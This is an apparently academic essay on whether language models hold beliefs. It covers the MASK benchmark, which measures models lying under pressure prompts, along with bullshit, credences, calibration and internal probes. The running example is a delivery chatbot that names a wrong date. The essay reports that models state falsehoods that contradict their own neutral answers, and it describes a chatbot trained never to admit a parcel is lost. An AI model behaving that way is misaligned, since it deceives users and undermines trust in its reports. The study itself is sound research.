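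In the other version, a model's history rules out the mental explanation. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models can't have communicative intent or a model of the reader's mind, because their training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might well learn to represent people's thoughts and preferences, especially if it is trained on people's ratings. Cognitive science is also too young for anyone to be confident about what history or body a mind must have.

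If these replies succeed, they weaken the case for saying that language models have no beliefs, but not the case for leaving belief out of the evaluation, which never relied on that claim. A functional evaluator can still use the same evidence to measure how often a model is right and to learn what its answers depend on. A model that gets the surgeon riddle wrong has a lower success rate on riddles, whether or not people make similar mistakes. If the chatbot said "Thursday" only because replies about deliveries often do, its answer didn't depend on a record.

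Grzankowski and colleagues think we should normally attribute a mind to something that appears to have one, unless we find a reason not to. This gives people who suspend judgement about machine minds altogether some reason to reconsider. But a functional evaluator need not suspend judgement. She may be convinced that the chatbot has beliefs and still not count them as support for its answer, just as a teacher can mark a proof without asking whether the student believes the theorem.

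### Has the evaluator already described a belief?

The most serious objection to this neutrality comes from dispositionalism, the view that believing something is just being disposed to speak, reason and act in certain ways. An evaluator might test the chatbot thoroughly and find that it still answers "Thursday" when she rewords the question, sets a reminder for Thursday when she asks for one, and says no when she asks whether the customer needs to be at home on Wednesday. She might then record all this and add that she takes no view on whether the chatbot believes that the package is coming on Thursday.

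A dispositionalist could object as follows:

1. To believe *p* is to have a certain pattern of dispositions.
2. The evaluator has shown that the chatbot has this pattern for "The package will arrive on Thursday."
3. So she has shown that the chatbot believes it.
4. So she isn't neutral about belief and is only avoiding the word.

She would be like an estate agent who describes a building's kitchen, bathroom and three bedrooms but takes no view on whether it is a home.

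This objection applies even more strongly to quasi-belief. As Chalmers points out, its definition is the same as interpretivism's definition of belief. If interpretivism is true, every quasi-belief is a belief, and we don't need a separate term.

The evaluator can accept the test results but reject the first premise, because dispositionalism is only one theory of belief among several. On a theory like Fodor's, she would also need to know whether the chatbot has the right kind of internal state. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions for recognising such a state. Other theories might require consciousness or emotional reactions. According to Chalmers, most philosophers don't think that being interpretable as a believer is enough for belief.

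Someone can describe a thing accurately without taking a view on what it is. People measured water's boiling point long before anyone knew that water is H₂O. They had described the behaviour of H₂O without committing themselves to any theory of its chemistry. In the same way, the evaluator may have described a belief without being committed to calling it one. The estate agent can't use this defence, because nobody seriously disputes what makes a building a home.

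This reply seems right to me as a defence of neutrality, but it doesn't help anyone who denies that the chatbot has beliefs.

DeVilling denies that AI systems have beliefs. If dispositionalism is true, a thorough enough set of DeVilling's own tests could prove that denial wrong, so a functional evaluator is safer leaving the question open than answering no.

Most evaluations also fall well short of the second premise. The original verdict on "Thursday" needed one output and one fact about the chatbot's input. A 96% success rate across hundreds of answers about different parcels doesn't establish a pattern of dispositions concerning any one parcel. Vardi and Sedoc's reliance certificate comes much closer, because it tests whether a recommendation survives repetition, rewording and changes in the situation. The more an evaluator tests a single claim in this way, the more her neutrality depends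 on rejecting or doubting dispositionalism.

Suppose she becomes convinced that dispositionalism is true. She should then say that the chatbot believes the package is coming on Thursday, but she has no reason to change her verdict on how well the claim is supported. A chatbot with no record could pass the same tests if training had given it a strong tendency to name Thursday. It would set the reminder for Thursday and tell the customer that she could go out on Wednesday. According to dispositionalism, it would firmly believe the date, but the customer would still have no good reason to stay at home on Thursday.

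## Which judgements about an output need something like a belief?

If the package doesn't come on Thursday, the customer may say that the chatbot lied to her. This is a different complaint from saying that it had no good basis for naming Thursday. A clerk who says "Thursday" when the record shows Friday may have misread the record, or he may have read it correctly and just want her to stop phoning. His statement is false and unsupported in both cases, but it is a lie only in the second case, because he believed the package would come on Friday.

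People also complain that chatbots don't care about the truth, that they are irrational, and that they are less sure than they sound. These complaints seem to be about the system's state of mind too, but some require no beliefs, and others require only quasi-beliefs, which are defined by how a system behaves.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure lying separately from inaccuracy. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made to get someone to accept it as true, and inaccuracy as having a false belief. A model can therefore be honest but wrong, and a more accurate model isn't automatically more honest. They complain that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty.

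Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, and the procedure for each is roughly as follows:

1. Give the model a *pressure prompt*, which supplies a reason to say something false. For instance, it might have to protect a company's reputation.
2. Ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, also ask two related questions.
3. If the neutral answers agree with each other, count them as the model's belief. Otherwise, record that it has no belief.
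4. Use a second language model to work out what each reply says about the fact, then compare the reply under pressure with the belief.

A mismatch counts as a lie. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten they list, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

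After GPT-4o had answered, they also took it out of its role and asked it whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 84% of the cases where that verdict was clearly "honest" or "lie". This supports the method somewhat, but a model could work out from the conversation that its earlier answer was false without having had the right answer in any sense when it gave the false one.

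Some later models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, a results page that uses 500 private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking turned on scores 95% for honesty and Llama 4 Maverick scores 50%. The best score is 96%, the same as in September 2025 on Scale AI's *MASK*, an earlier edition. The score is the share of examples on which the model doesn't lie, so it includes evasive replies and cases where the model showed no consistent belief. Because these make up about 25% to 35% of the results, a score of 95% doesn't show that a model told the truth 95% of the time.

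A good MASK score may not predict how a model behaves in other situations either. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception, and found no statistically significant relationship. With so few models, the comparison could have missed a real relationship.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether models really believe things, and define belief for their purposes as a consistent answer given without pressure. This is close to a quasi-belief, and the procedure requires nothing more. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the test as comparing a model's replies with its "knowledge", but the procedure is the same.

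Saying that a model quasi-believes the answer it gives without pressure captures why that answer has a special status. If a chatbot says "Thursday" to an angry customer and "Friday" to everyone else, we want to call "Friday" its real answer because it fits the chatbot's answers to related questions. We could describe the results even more cautiously, as a difference between what a model outputs with and without pressure, but that would leave this out.

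Ren and colleagues build the other half of the definition, the intent to mislead, into their scenarios and don't check for it. Some scenarios ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or to write disinformation for others to read. A speechwriter who writes falsehoods for a politician has done something wrong, but it seems more natural to say that the politician lies when he gives the speech. Some of the benchmark's lies may therefore be closer to helping someone else lie.

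In 27% of the private examples, the model's input already contains the relevant facts, and there are no neutral questions. The delivery chatbot would be in this position if the retailer had told it that a parcel was lost and asked it to keep customers happy. Anyone who sees the input can tell that "Thursday" contradicts it, so the output is unsupported, but the chatbot might still have misread the instructions.

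### Indifference to truth

In October 2024, a commercial chatbot with no access to a clock told a user that it was 3:47 PM in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that it had no real-time information, it apologised and agreed that it couldn't know. DeVilling, who reports the exchange, doesn't think the first answer was a lie. The chatbot may not have had any view about the time for its answer to contradict, and its apology may show only that it tends to agree with users.

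In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a liar must have some idea of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. A clerk who gives a caller whatever delivery day will end the call fastest is bullshitting, even if the package happens to come that day.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea in their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is Bullshit*. They distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers made it to write convincingly human text. They prefer this description to "hallucination", which suggests the system is trying to perceive the world and failing.

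DeVilling puts the indifference in the training process. On this version, an output is bullshit when the force of its claim depends on the impression it makes on the audience and not on the evidence. DeVilling argues that training on human ratings has this effect by design, since it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth". The charge is against the reward, so it doesn't require the chatbot to have beliefs or quasi-beliefs. (It also means that the system in *The Polite Liar* isn't a liar, as DeVilling accepts.)

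Developers do reward correct answers. Raters can prefer an answer because it is true, and much of the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models rewards only correct answers. DeVilling notes that truthfulness is among the principles Anthropic uses in training, but replies that the ratings still favour helpfulness. This supports the claim that truth competes with other goals in training, but it doesn't show that truth has no effect on the reward.

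Tests that give credit for lucky guesses encourage a model to invent a date when it has none. But such guessing isn't indifference to truth. A student who guesses at every exam question she can't answer wants her guesses to be right.

Even if the training reward didn't depend on truth, that wouldn't show that the resulting system ignores truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, not for having true beliefs, but people keep track of the truth about many things because it is useful. A model might keep track of it because this helps with predicting text or pleasing raters. Changing the date in the tracking record would again be a good test of whether the delivery chatbot does this.

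This test doesn't need quasi-beliefs either. Frankfurt's original charge of bullshit needs more than quasi-beliefs, because it applies only to someone who could care about the truth and doesn't. It doesn't apply to a stopped clock, which shows the same time whatever the real time is but can't care about the truth.

### When is a contradiction irrational?

If a chatbot says that a package will arrive only on Thursday and later says that it will arrive only on Friday, at least one of these claims is false. We can say this without deciding whether the chatbot believes either of them. Calling the chatbot irrational is a further criticism. A toaster is neither rational nor irrational, and Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether language models are like toasters in this respect. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

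1. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. A false belief is defective just because it is false.
2. The internal states of a model that has only been through pretraining have a different standard, which is how much they help to predict text.
3. So such a model has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world.
4. Post-training that rewards truthfulness can give those states a new purpose, and truth then becomes part of their standard.
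5. The world contains no contradictions, so a system that aims at truth ought to be coherent.

They explain the first step by comparing belief with imagination. If you believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant and you aren't, something has gone wrong, but nothing has if you only imagine it. A pretrained model is meant to predict text, so a false picture of the world that predicted the text well would not be a fault. The text also contradicts itself constantly, so there is little reason to demand coherence from a model that is supposed to imitate it.

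Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a model might acquire the aim of truth not only from post-training but also from a camera, or from pretraining on text that developers deliberately selected for being true. They admit that post-training may not connect a model closely enough to the truth, because human raters reward what they *think* is true.

If this argument is right, DeVilling can't easily accuse chatbots of irrationality. If training really gave no weight to truth, chatbots would have no beliefs, so their contradictions would not be irrational.

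On Hofweber and colleagues' account, having quasi-beliefs isn't enough to make a model irrational when it contradicts itself. Two models could behave in exactly the same way and have the same quasi-beliefs, but if only one came from training that rewarded truth, only that one would be irrational for contradicting itself. Someone who thinks a system's current behaviour matters more than its history could reasonably reject this.

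Hofweber and colleagues extend the argument to degrees of belief, which philosophers call *credences*. They ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that mean yes, which they call $as(p)$, and of all those that mean no, $ds(p)$. The model's credence in *p* is then:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose we ask whether the package will arrive on Thursday. If replies meaning yes have a total probability of 60%, replies meaning no have 20%, and the remaining 20% goes to replies such as "I can't help with that", the credence is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

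The definition doesn't require the credences in *p* and not-*p* to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce to explain why the credences should. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that the package will arrive on Thursday and 0.6 that it won't. We can measure the model's inaccuracy by adding its squared errors, as in the Brier score.

| Credences in "Thursday" and "not Thursday" | Inaccuracy if it comes on Thursday | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
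|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The second pair is more accurate whatever happens. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that are more accurate whatever happens, so a system that aims at accuracy has a reason to avoid credences that break the rules. A retailer that shows the two numbers to customers has the same reason to avoid numbers that break them, whether or not the numbers are anyone's credences.

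It is hard to test whether a particular model is irrational. A model that contradicts itself may be failing to pursue the truth, or it may be accurately imitating contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control.

### Does confidence respond to evidence?

Rational people also change their beliefs when they learn something new. Hofweber and colleagues don't yet hold language models to this standard, because they think it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. For a delivery chatbot, though, the tracking record in its input seems a good candidate for evidence.

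Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, treat passages in a prompt as evidence in this way. On the Bayesian theory of evidence, a passage *E* supports a hypothesis *H* if it makes *H* more probable given the background knowledge θ:

$$P(H \mid E, \theta) > P(H \mid \theta)$$

A passage counts against *H* if it makes *H* less probable, and is irrelevant if it leaves the probability unchanged. Stronger evidence should raise the probability more than weaker evidence does.

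Kim and colleagues asked two OpenAI models questions with and without such passages. These are the averages for school science questions, when the models stated their confidence as a number:

| Passage in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo: confidence | Accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 67% | 93% | 73% |
| Good evidence | 94% | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| Irrelevant | 71% | 53% | 86% | 70% |
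| False | 83% | 57% | 88% | 68% |
| Good evidence plus false sentences | 95% | 85% | 98% | 91% |
| Right answer reached by guesswork | 84% | 85% | 90% | 88% |

Good evidence raised the models' confidence, as it should. Irrelevant passages lowered it, though they should have made no difference. Accuracy fell as well, so the passages seem to have distracted the models rather than made them cautious. Adding false sentences to good evidence hardly affected confidence.

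The passages in the last row gave the right answer but attributed it to something like a guess or a vague memory. The models used the answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose by 18 percentage points. Their stated confidence didn't rise, but two other measures of confidence rose slightly. So whether the models seemed to respond to the poor reasoning depended partly on how Kim and colleagues measured confidence.

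In another test, the models stated higher confidence when the evidence was more recent, more detailed, or from a reputable source instead of an anonymous post. Their accuracy didn't always increase with their confidence.

The results for false evidence are harder to interpret than Kim and colleagues suggest. They measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and a false passage can change the answer. On maths problems, false working raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. This is bad for users, but a perfect Bayesian who trusted the passage would also have become more confident in the wrong answer. If someone forges a tracking record to show Friday, a chatbot with no reason to suspect forgery should become more confident in Friday. A clearer test would measure the probability the chatbot assigned to one fixed answer, such as Thursday,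 before and after it read the forged record.

Both models are also old, so the figures may not describe current ones.

Kim and colleagues present their experiments as a test of whether a model believes its own responses. A functional evaluator can use all of the results, because the experiments need only a passage, a confidence signal and an answer key. She would need to assume credences only to say that the model had failed to revise its beliefs properly. Quasi-credences would be enough to describe the pattern.

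### Is the model really 70% sure?

Researchers often say that a model is 70% confident in an answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers usually mean this literally, rather than as shorthand for a number they calculated. On this reading, researchers are claiming that the model has a credence, a mental state of the same kind as a person's.

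Keeling and Street consider two other readings of the claim. It might be about the probability of the next token, but researchers also attribute confidence in propositions about films and capital cities. Or it might be about a useful number researchers can extract from the model, whatever its source. Keeling and Street reply that many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty. Some warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if confidence involves more than producing calibrated numbers.

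This is persuasive about researchers who write that way, but less so about engineers who want a number to display beside an answer. Keeling and Street allow that some of them may not mean it literally. Ren and colleagues are a mixed case because they think evidence for real beliefs in language models is growing, but define "belief" by a test of consistency.

Keeling and Street then ask whether these literal claims are true. They find it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but consider the evidence inconclusive. For example, a model that navigates a simulated room by text might have credences about where things are, but it might instead rely on patterns in how people write about rooms.

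Even if credences exist, researchers may be measuring something else. The percentage a model states is a random sample from several it might have stated. Asking many times and counting the answers avoids that problem, but the count depends on settings the user chooses, such as temperature.

| Setting | Share of answers that say "Thursday" |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% |
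| Temperature 2 | 55% |
| Temperature 1, choosing only from the likeliest words that together reach 50% | 100% |

The model's weights are the same in every row, so any credence it has in Thursday is presumably the same too. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, which is typical in training, and sampling from all the words. This gives a principled number, but they say we still lack an account of why that number should match a credence.

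None of this matters to a retailer that wants a calibrated number, because it can choose any settings, keep them fixed, and check how often the answers are right. It matters if we accuse a chatbot of sounding surer than it is, because that accusation compares its words with its state of mind. We could instead compare its words with a quasi-credence limited to particular settings. But according to Keeling and Street, researchers mean real credences, so using quasi-credences would change their claim, even if the new claim were easier to defend.

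### Looking for beliefs inside the model

We often find out what people believe by watching what they do when something is at stake. If someone has to choose between getting a dollar if it rains and getting a dollar if it snows, their choice shows which they think is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the dollar and may not want it. They recommend looking inside the model instead, since researchers can see every number there.

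The usual tool is a *probe*, a small separate program. Researchers run many true and false sentences through the language model and record some of its internal activity for each one. They then train the probe to classify each sentence as true or false from that activity alone. This is a little like judging from a brain scan whether someone believes what they are reading.

A probe can accurately label sentences as true or false without detecting truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but the sentences they used contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

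Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as belief-like. Each comes in degrees.

| Condition | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know | Other properties, such as "true and easy to check online", fit the same sentences |
| Coherence | It treats rewordings alike, and a sentence and its negation as opposites | "Believed by most Westerners" could pass too |
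| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way for every subject | Marks and Tegmark found different patterns for positive and negative sentences about cities |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing text | Nobody understands well how a model produces its text overall |

The last condition rules out information that is present in the model but has no effect on its output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella when it rains. Researchers could alter its internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, and see whether it recommends a newspaper instead. If it does, the representation was helping to guide its answer.

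This condition also partly addresses a worry from Keeling and Street. They note that if a model happened to have stronger desires about true sentences, a probe could predict which sentences are true by detecting something like a desire. The condition helps because we would expect a desire and a belief to affect the model's recommendations differently.

Researchers can change how honest a model appears by altering its internal activity. Ren and colleagues improved the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 7 and 13 percentage points this way. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 54% to as much as 81%. These results show that something inside the models affects whether they contradict their neutral answers. It might be a representation of truth, but it might also be a general tendency to write more carefully,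 which wouldn't meet the other three conditions.

Even successful probes wouldn't satisfy everyone. Hofweber and colleagues would ask whether truth was the standard for the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many theories of belief don't require internal representations. They chose their conditions partly because these are useful to people who study language models.

Quasi-beliefs depend only on how a system behaves, so they can't replace this kind of evidence. Suppose a retailer has trained its chatbot never to admit that a parcel is lost. The chatbot says that a lost parcel will arrive on Thursday, whether the customer is angry or calm, and says the same when a researcher asks neutrally. Under the MASK procedure, it would count as honest but mistaken, and if the rest of its behaviour fitted too, it would quasi-believe that the parcel was coming. Hofweber and colleagues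 accept that their measure of credence has the same limitation, because it also relies on the model's answers. They think it is unclear whether we can make sense of a language model's belief apart from the text it produces.

If we can, a probe that met the four conditions might show that the chatbot represented the parcel as lost all along. The customer's complaint would then be much stronger than a complaint about a bad guess. If the carrier's record was in the chatbot's input, the retailer could confirm without a probe that "Thursday" had no support, but it would need one to find out whether the chatbot had lied.
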